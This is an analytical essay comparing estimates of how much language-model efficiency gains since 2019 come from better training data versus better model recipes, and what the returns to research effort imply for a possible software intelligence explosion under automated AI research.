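*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), argues that data account for most of the algorithmic progress in recent years. The main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that models are tested on. Millidge also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each earned about $1 billion in revenue, mostly from large AI developers.

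Neither point gives a compute multiplier. Some of Qwen3's advantage comes from training on more text, which takes more compute, and spending on data only shows what developers think it is worth. Millidge admits that the evidence is thin and proposes training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute each time.

Ho has since moved towards Millidge's view. In Epoch AI's essay, he points out that progress of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, even though their designs don't look that different. He now thinks most of the gain comes from better data, along with a few model changes that help more at larger scale, but he isn't sure the numbers add up.

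### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Patel and Han ran a larger version of Millidge's experiment in 2026. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and include changes to the optimizer, the initialisation and how the model represents word order. The datasets range from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb.

They trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each recipe and dataset, they tried several model sizes at each budget and chose the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same dataset. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. They scored models by their average on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly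 multiple-choice.

Patel and Han report these gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP:

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Range per year (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45× to 1.57× |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19× to 1.29× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

They describe the data gain as 3.24 times the model gain, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale the difference is smaller. Better data halved the compute requirement 3.6 times and better recipes halved it 1.9 times, so data supplied about two-thirds of the summed gains:

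ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) ≈ 0.66

The model gain is less certain than its range suggests. For most recipes, Patel and Han tuned the learning rate at only five combinations of model size and training length and used a formula for the rest. They also used the same batch size throughout, which may have suited some recipes better than others. Oddly, the NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe at the largest budget, although it did better at smaller ones and had a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu.

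### Why the joint gain is 15× rather than 44×

If the two gains were independent, using the new data and the new recipe together would save about 44× (12.0 × 3.7). The measured joint gain is about 15×, so each improvement seems to save much less compute once the other is in place.

This makes data's share depend on the order in which we count the improvements. Suppose both separate gains are relative to the 2019 recipe and data. If we count the data first, the new data save 12.0× and the new recipe saves a further 1.25×, so data's share of the logarithmic gain is 92%. If we count the recipe first, it saves 3.7× and the new data save a further 4.1× or so, so data's share is 52%. The average is 72%.

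Patel and Han nevertheless conclude that the gains from recipes and data are mostly independent. They trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A formula that adds an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores.

That figure is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. For just four combinations (old recipe and old data, new recipe only, new data only, and both new), the logarithms of the gains are 0, 1.31, 2.48 and 2.71. A formula that adds separate effects for recipe and data explains 94% of the variation among these four numbers, even though the joint gain is only a third of the product of the two separate gains. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, such a formula would fit scores equally well.

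### The case for model improvements

Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion for 2012 to 2023. Of the 3,360× gain they estimate at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, 352× came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Another 3.7× came from a better balance between model size and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models in 2020, and the Chinchilla study corrected that advice in 2022. All other changes to models and training contributed 2.6×.

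Gundlach and colleagues took an upper estimate of 3× for data from the DCLM results, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. They didn't train any models on different datasets themselves, and they consider the estimate highly uncertain and leave it out of their total. If we include it, data account for 12% of the logarithmic gain. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. Even if better data explained that whole gap, data would account for only 19% of that larger logarithmic gain.

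The 352× figure for Transformers is also uncertain, because it comes from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with at most 29 million parameters and LSTMs with at most 20.5 million, all on C4. They subtracted an estimated floor from the loss and found that the remaining loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. With those exponents, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute budget grows tenfold.

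The LSTM runs used at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers had to extrapolate the curves about 100,000-fold to reach 2023 budgets. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Ho and colleagues statistically estimated the Transformer's advantage at only 7.2×, with a 95% interval from 3.3× to 45.7×.

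### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the starting date. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so a comparison that starts in 2019 leaves out the largest model improvement in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Without it, their 3,360× falls to about 9.5×. The table shows how this changes data's share, and what happens if we then replace their data estimate with Patel and Han's:

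| Basis for comparison | Model gain | Data gain | Data's share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2023, large budget | 3,360× | 3× | 12% |
| The same, without the move to Transformers | 9.5× | 3× | 33% |
| The same, with the newer data estimate | 9.5× | 12.0× | 52% |
| 2019 to 2025, small budget | 3.7× | 12.0× | 66% |

The third row mixes budgets and periods, so it only shows how much each choice matters.

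The end date also matters because Gundlach and colleagues stop in 2023, just before quality classifiers greatly improved the public datasets. They mention DCLM's claim of a 10× gain from its own dataset, but DCLM came out in 2024. Their revised study also cites Patel and Han's result as a sign that newer datasets could have a larger effect.

The compute budget explains some of the remaining difference. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the Chinchilla correction saves 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP but almost nothing at 10¹⁹. Patel and Han's test would not have measured this gain at any budget, because they chose the best model size for every recipe, including those from before 2022. They also don't list mixture-of-experts designs among the changes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. Gundlach and colleagues credit those designs with compute savings of up to 2×.

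The effect of scale on the data gain is harder to predict. Patel and Han suggest that filtering may matter less for larger models, but their budgets were too small to exhaust even OpenWebText. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, just over twice their largest budget, would use each of its 9 billion tokens once. Larger runs would have to repeat OpenWebText, so it would suffer from repetition as well as lower quality.

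The studies also used different tests. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, an older standard test text. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on C4. Patel and Han used questions that resemble the educational text newer filters select. Better data could therefore raise scores substantially on Patel and Han's questions while doing little for the loss in the other two studies, so the unexplained 6.5× does not establish an upper limit on what data have contributed to benchmark scores.

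These differences also help to explain why Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57× a year is so far below Ho and colleagues' estimate. Halving the compute requirement every eight months would reduce it 512× over six years, compared with 15× at Patel and Han's rate. Patel and Han add that they didn't test improvements to tokenizers, and that some model changes help mainly with long texts. But Ho and colleagues' rate may be too high. According to the Epoch AI essay, Parker Whitfill argues that they wrongly assume all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for this could reduce the growth rate to as little as a ninth of their estimate.

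The rate may also count gains from older innovations as new progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that Ho and colleagues' method would do this with the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, even if developers had changed only their compute budgets since 2018.

### A contest with the data held fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, about the level of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants can change almost anything except the text, so any saving comes from models, training methods or software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the contest as a small-scale version of pretraining research and notes that AI agents had set four recent records by April 2026 (METR, 2026).

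The original run in May 2024 took 45 minutes. According to Modded-NanoGPT (2024), the project that hosts the contest, the time had fallen to 3 minutes by early 2025, and the training text had shrunk from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. Several changes each cut the time by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, including a new optimizer called Muon and a more efficient form of attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another. In June 2026, Yiping Wang (2026) reported a new record of 77.34 seconds, about 35 times faster than the original run.

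*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026), a separate analysis of these records, estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, with other software improvements contributing only about 1.1×. It puts the total gain at roughly 30×, or 1.6× a year over the seven years since GPT-2. It uses that period because many of the winning changes were invented before the contest began. Over the two years of the contest alone, the rate would be more than 5× a year.

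The speedrun's gain is far larger than the 3.7× that Patel and Han measured for model recipes. One likely reason is that contestants optimised for one small model and one loss target, whereas OLMo 2's developers designed their recipe for much larger models. When the organisers scaled up an October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for an earlier replication. That 2.5× saving is smaller than the speedup of about 3.5× that the small version had already achieved over its own starting point.

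If we compare the speedrun's 35× with Patel and Han's 12.0× for data, data's share falls to 41%. But this comparison is biased against data, because nobody optimised the text for the speedrun's target in the same way.

Gundlach also estimates the gain from better data by comparing GPT-2 with replications by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. The smallest GPT-2 may have been trained on about 100 billion tokens, including many repeats. Karpathy matched its HellaSwag score with fewer than 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a gain of about 10×. Gundlach thinks better text accounts for only a 2× to 4× gain, and that the rest comes from avoiding repetition and choosing a better training length.

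Whether data or models have saved more therefore depends partly on what we count as a data improvement. If we count the full 10× and compare it with the speedrun's 30×, data accounts for 40% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. If we count 2× to 4×, its share is 17% to 29%. These figures are rough because OpenAI never published full details of GPT-2's training and FineWeb-Edu may suit HellaSwag particularly well.

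### A contest in which the data can change

Karpathy's nanochat, a program for training small chatbots, has its own speed contest. The target is the largest GPT-2's CORE score of 25.65, and contestants may change the dataset. The records in early 2026 were:

| Date | Main change | Hours on eight H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | First record | 3.04 |
| 2 February | Less precise but faster arithmetic | 2.91 |
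| 5 February | Larger batches | 2.76 |
| 4 March | ClimbMix instead of FineWeb-Edu | 2.02 |
| 9 March | Changes found by an AI research agent | 1.80 |

The switch to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, made training 1.37 times faster. That is the largest step in the table and accounts for 60% of the total logarithmic gain. The run also used a smaller model than the previous record run, so the dataset may not explain the whole speedup.

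Random variation makes the size of each step uncertain. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy repeated the ClimbMix run seven times and got scores from 25.1 to 26.8, with three below the target. The average was 25.7, compared with 26.0 for the previous record, so the difference in times may slightly overstate what the switch saved. It probably understates the saving from the final step, which averaged 26.9, well above the target. Karpathy didn't shorten that run further because he also wanted to match the previous record's loss.

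Karpathy had already tried replacing FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb, DCLM and Ai2's Olmo data, and each swap made the results worse. This is surprising because DCLM-Baseline clearly beat FineWeb-Edu on the same CORE tests in Li and colleagues' larger runs.

The total cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen much further, from $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, or about 600×, according to an estimate by Karpathy quoted in Willison (2026). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a possible breakdown: 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from software that uses the chips more efficiently. If hardware is excluded, data would account for 45% of the gain on a log scale. But this breakdown is a guess at how the factors might combine, and the paper doesn't test them separately.

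### What model research made possible

A compute multiplier may also leave out the main value of model research. Patel and Han argue that much of this research made larger runs possible, rather than making runs of a given size more efficient. As models grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and moving data between chips can take too long. Better initialisation and normalisation help keep training stable, and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, uses less memory.

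Such improvements show little or no benefit in a small experiment, because the old recipe also works at that size. In a large run, the old recipe might never match the new one's performance, however much compute the developer used. Gundlach and colleagues note that the multiplier is then undefined.

This omission could be large, since growth in compute has mattered even more than efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, while efficiency improved 22,000-fold. The researchers who made such large runs feasible deserve some of the credit for that growth.

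But larger datasets were necessary too. Four passes through OpenWebText would supply 36 billion tokens, enough for a compute-optimal run of about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is roughly a millionth of the compute in a current frontier run, so even a perfectly stable recipe couldn't use today's budgets well on OpenWebText alone.

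## Does research effort buy more from data than from architecture?

In Patel and Han's small training runs, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. This doesn't show that a developer should assign its next researcher to data, because the larger gain may have taken far more work or come from easy improvements that can't be repeated. To compare the two kinds of research, we have to compare each gain with the research effort that produced it.

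The comparison also matters for forecasts of AI progress. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI systems take over the rest, research effort could grow enormously, and the speed of progress will depend on how much the extra effort improves efficiency.

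### Defining the returns

Economists describe the returns to research effort with a parameter, r. Doubling cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) multiplies efficiency by 2 to the power r. This doubles efficiency if r = 1, quadruples it if r = 2, and raises it by 41% if r = 0.5.

If A is efficiency, S is cumulative effort and k is a constant, this means

A = k × Sʳ

Taking logarithms gives ln A = ln k + r × ln S. Efficiency therefore grows r times as fast as cumulative effort, so

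r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of S)

These are logarithmic growth rates, so a gain of 1.51× a year counts as ln 1.51, or 0.41.

The power law comes from a standard model of research by the economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here I is effort per year and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as efficiency improves. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up with more effort, and is below 1 if researchers often duplicate each other's work. Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up over time shows that A^β grows in proportion to the total of I^λ. If λ is 1, that total is cumulative effort, and r is 1/β. In general, r is λ/β.

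When effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort. Researchers therefore often estimate r by dividing efficiency growth by the growth of yearly effort, which is easier to measure. This shortcut can be badly wrong. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Its efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year, which suggests an r of about 2.4, but a full statistical fit gave 0.83. The estimates differ partly because cumulative effort grows quickly in a young project, even if yearly effort doesn't. For example, a team that stays the same size doubles its cumulative effort in its second year.

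### Why 1 is the threshold

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains what happens next. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort doubles too. Replacing I with a multiple of A in Jones's model makes the growth rate of A proportional to

A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If r is below 1, each improvement adds too little research effort to make up for the greater difficulty of the next one, so progress slows. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the later doublings take:

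| Returns | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| r = 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |

People call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion because it needs no new hardware. With r = 1.5, the model reaches infinite efficiency in under five years, which is impossible. As Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

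The model also fits data research imperfectly. A data multiplier measures compute saved in training, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how much compute each one uses while working. Better data can still help, because the developer can use the saved compute to train smarter AI researchers. However, the threshold of 1 is exact only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to effective training compute.

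### Existing estimates

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software:

| Field | Measure of effort | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
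| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The chess estimate uses 255 measurements of efficiency. The other estimates each use a single average growth rate, so they depend heavily on the researchers' prior assumptions. By comparison, the researchers put r for the whole US economy at only about 0.25.

Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, again counting papers. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 across language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

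Ho and Whitfill's other estimate uses OpenAI's staff and computing budgets. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3×. Compute accounts for roughly two-thirds of research spending, so they give it two-thirds of the weight, and combined effort grows about 3.2× a year. They assume efficiency grew 3× a year, so r is just under 1.

All these figures fall sharply if the number of AI researchers grows but the compute for their experiments doesn't. Ho and Whitfill's simplest model gives labour a weight of one-third, so r falls by two-thirds when only labour grows. An estimate of 1.9 becomes about 0.6, and none of their estimates stays above 1.

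On the other hand, efficiency may be growing faster than they assumed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that such estimates rely on the older figure of 3× a year. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho now favours 10× and expects this to raise r several-fold. But if r is calculated by dividing growth rates, it rises only 2.1-fold, the ratio of ln 10 to ln 3. That would raise the OpenAI estimate to about 2, or to about 0.7 with experiment compute held fixed.

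None of the estimates for AI separates data from algorithms. Ho and Whitfill's measures of efficiency and effort each combine the two, so an r of 1.5 could reflect high returns to data and low returns to architecture, the reverse, or similar returns to each.

### Comparing data with model recipes

Patel and Han's yearly gains are the best available starting point for separating them. The gain was 1.51× for data and 1.24× for model recipes, so

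ln 1.51 / ln 1.24 = 0.412 / 0.215 ≈ 1.9

If cumulative effort grew equally fast on both sides, r for data is 1.9 times r for model recipes. The ratio doesn't depend on how fast effort grew, but the values of r do:

| Yearly growth in cumulative effort | r for data | r for model recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.5× | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| 2× | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 3× | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Assuming effort doubled every year, both values are well below 1. Data research could therefore have much better returns than architecture research and still not be enough for progress to accelerate.

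The two values of r are equal if effort on data grew 1.9 times as fast as effort on model recipes. For example, if effort on model recipes grew 1.5× a year, effort on data must have grown 2.2× a year. Over six years, cumulative work would then grow about 11-fold on models and 106-fold on data. Such a difference is possible because a field that starts with very little prior work can grow by a large factor without employing many people.

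Suppose that by 2019 researchers had put 100 years of work into model recipes and 10 into data, and that each field then received another 90. Cumulative effort grew tenfold for data but only 1.9-fold for models. With gains of 12.0× from data and 3.7× from models, the returns parameter r is 1.1 for data and 2.0 for models. Data has the lower r even though the same 90 years of work produced a much larger gain there.

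These two results are consistent because r measures the effect of doubling all past effort, and a doubling takes less work in a young field. For a developer deciding where to put one more researcher, the useful quantity is r/S, the proportional gain from one more year of work. In this example it is 1.1/100 for data and 2.0/190 for models, both about 1.1%. Data research had much better returns over the whole period, but by the end another year of work would have produced about the same gain in either field.

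The gains are also uncertain. Patel and Han's one-standard-deviation ranges would allow a ratio from about 1.5 to 2.6. The overlap between the gains matters more, because the ratio is about 11 if we count data first and about 1.1 if we count the recipe first.

The ratio could fall below 1 if model progress were measured differently. Gundlach's estimate of model progress from the NanoGPT speedrun is about 1.6× a year since GPT-2, slightly more than the data gain.

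### What counts as effort

Nobody has published a good time series of the effort spent on data research, and there are several ways to measure it. Counting researchers is the simplest, but it misses help from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a feature of Transformers that owes much to work on computer vision. Data research has also had outside help. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, for example, learned from page ratings by Llama 3 70B, so it relied on all the work that went into that model. If we count only the people who built the dataset, we underestimate the effort and overestimate the returns.

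Experiments also need compute. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. The split between the two was probably very different for public datasets. At $2 an hour, the 80,000 H100 hours of experiments behind FineWeb would cost $160,000, or $20,000 for each of its eight authors. Their salaries may well have cost more. Comparing data and architecture research by spending could therefore give a different ranking from comparing them by researchers or chip hours.

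Developers also buy data. According to Epoch AI's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model can practise and be scored. It isn't clear that this spending counts as research, because a company has to pay more experts when it wants expert answers in another subject, whereas it can reuse a better filtering rule for free. If we do count these purchases as research effort, effort on data has probably grown very fast, and its returns look much flatter.

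Millidge thinks spending on labelled data may be growing 3× to 4× a year, though without firm evidence. This growth rate shouldn't be used to calculate r from Patel and Han's data gain, because that gain comes from public web datasets, which developers made without most of this spending. Dividing the gain by growth of 3.5× a year would give an r of only 0.33. To calculate the returns on purchased data, we would need the gains in the private models that use it.

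Even a long record of effort and efficiency might not answer the question. Erdil and colleagues had 67 years of figures for the US economy, but researcher numbers and productivity rose together so closely that, for estimating λ and β separately, the series held only about as much information as three independent years. They couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. The record for data covers six years, with one dataset per year.

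### What AI agents have found so far

Automated researchers may do better with data than past trends suggest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, notes that many past improvements to pretraining data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. An AI system can write a new filter, train a small model on the filtered data and check the model's score. Two studies from 2026 tested AI agents on this kind of work.

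*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to choose documents from ClimbMix, the Nvidia dataset that produced the largest speedup in nanochat's contest. An agent writes a program that selects about 2.6% of ClimbMix's 553 million documents. The program can use features such as a document's length, repetitiveness and topic, and how well another model predicts its text. The system then trains four copies of a small model on a sample of the selected text and gives the agent their average result, which the agent uses to revise the program.

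The researchers ran this loop for 200 steps with each of three language models, once to lower the loss and once to raise the CORE score. Each small training run took about 10 minutes on one H100, and testing all 1,200 programs took about 800 H100 hours, a hundredth of what FineWeb's experiments took. However, the agents started from text people had already curated.

The agents' programs mostly avoided keeping only the top-scoring documents. The program that reduced loss the most chose a third of its documents at random. It chose the rest by comparing documents in groups of three and usually keeping the best, with some randomness to preserve variety.

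Meng and colleagues then used the winning programs to train larger models. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better, and takes the better of the two winning programs at each size:

| Model size | Random documents | Agent's selection | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9954 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8886 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7791 | 0.8202 |
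| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7334 | 0.7766 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7064 | 0.7499 |

The agents beat the classifier easily, but they barely beat random selection. Moving from the 897-million-parameter model to the largest one took about 2.3 times the compute and lowered the loss by 0.029. At that rate, the agents' advantage of 0.0012 over random selection at 897 million parameters is worth about 3% of the compute, and the advantage had disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters.

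This test favours random selection, because the researchers measured loss on other documents from ClimbMix, which a random sample resembles more closely than a filtered sample does. CORE scores avoid that problem. At 1.3 billion parameters, the better of the agents' programs scored 27.3, against 26.1 for random selection and 24.7 for the DCLM classifier. Based on how quickly scores rose between the two largest models, the 1.2-point gain over random selection would be a multiplier of about 1.5. But scores varied so much between runs that the gain wasn't statistically significant.

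Nanochat also allows a rough comparison with work on models. After the switch to ClimbMix, an AI agent that could change the model and training settings, but not the data, made training 1.12 times faster. Measured by loss, the agents in *AutoData* gained at most about 1.03× from choosing better documents within ClimbMix. This is weak evidence because the agents had different budgets and targets, but it gives no sign that automated research gets more from data than from models once the data are good.

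The other study, *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), gave agents a pool that left more room for improvement. The agents chose 10,000 of 665,000 examples to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. After at most ten rounds of testing and revision, all the agents beat the best random selection on average. Those based on Codex and Qwen came close to published methods designed by people, while one based on Kimi did worse. An agent also clearly beat the strongest filter in the comparison when choosing image-caption pairs to pretrain a small CLIP model.

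Matching existing methods within ten rounds could save researchers a lot of time. But the agents may have learned about those methods from their training data. If so, the study measures how quickly they can apply known ideas, while r depends on how quickly they can find new ones.

### Does data research need less compute?

Architecture research may need ever larger experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. A researcher who tested them only on small models might have dismissed them. Conversely, many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5 and is quoted in Epoch AI's essay.

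It is unclear how much this would slow automated research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI developers can replace experiment compute with research labour. In their basic analysis, labour was a good substitute for compute. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, labour and compute were strong complements, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra compute. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that an intelligence explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments must grow this way, but that nobody knows whether they must.

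Ho's essay identifies a further problem. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, even without new ideas. A study that compares efficiency with research effort would attribute that increase to research and so overestimate r. Automated researchers wouldn't get this part of the gain unless training runs kept growing.

Ho thinks this bottleneck may be weaker for data, and suggests that building better training environments might be enough for an explosion. As evidence, he notes that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He argues that better data explains this more easily than architectures that need scale do. He considers an explosion less likely than he did before writing the essay, but doesn't rule one out.

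Small experiments ranked datasets fairly reliably in Li and colleagues' tests, but they are less reliable for predicting the size of a gain. The selection programs in *AutoData* lost their advantage when the model grew from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, a small increase compared with the gap between either model and frontier models. An automated researcher that tested only small models could find thousands of filters that don't help large models.

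### Easy gains and the supply of text

Research on both data and architecture has diminishing returns, since each idea can be discovered only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites one easy gain in each field that researchers have already used up, namely removing duplicate text and correcting the balance between model size and training tokens.

Data research, unlike architecture research, is also limited by the supply of text. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's comparison are selections from the same web archive, and a filter can only choose from the text in that archive. As selections get closer to the best possible one, further work on filtering must produce ever smaller gains, however many researchers do it. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress.

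Filters may also lose value as training runs grow. Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text, though only near 10³⁰ FLOP. Some architecture gains have grown with scale, and a better architecture works on any text. But an architecture can't supply facts missing from the training set, so it doesn't remove the need for more data.

Synthetic data and training environments could extend the supply, and automated researchers might have their greatest advantage in producing them. Programs can check answers quickly in mathematics and code, and Chan and colleagues note that AI research is partly like this, since an agent can make a change and see whether training improves. In biology, checking an answer may take a slow and expensive laboratory experiment, and human experts may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. Returns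 to data research could therefore stay high in some subjects while falling in others.

This makes the effect on forecasts hard to judge, even if data turn out to be the main source of progress. Ho and Whitfill write that this finding could make an explosion less likely, presumably because better algorithms are easier to produce by thought alone than better data. They also give the counterargument that AI systems can check and filter data, invent more varied problems and build training environments, so a field that depends on data could still accelerate.

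### Measuring the returns directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers can learn little more from historical records and should run experiments instead. One proposal is to give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much progress each group makes.

AI agents would make it practical to extend this to data and architecture. An experimenter could give copies of the same agent the same starting recipe, chips and time, but let some change only the data and others only the architecture. The efficiency gained after 100, 200 and 400 hours would show how quickly returns diminish on each side. This would measure the value of further work from a given starting point without requiring an estimate of how much effort people had already spent.

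The experimenter would have to repeat the test with several starting datasets, because agents that start with raw web pages can make easy gains that are no longer available with ClimbMix. The winning changes would also need testing in much larger models. Those final runs could use more compute than all the agents' experiments combined, but without them, a side might win because it is better at finding improvements that work only in small models.
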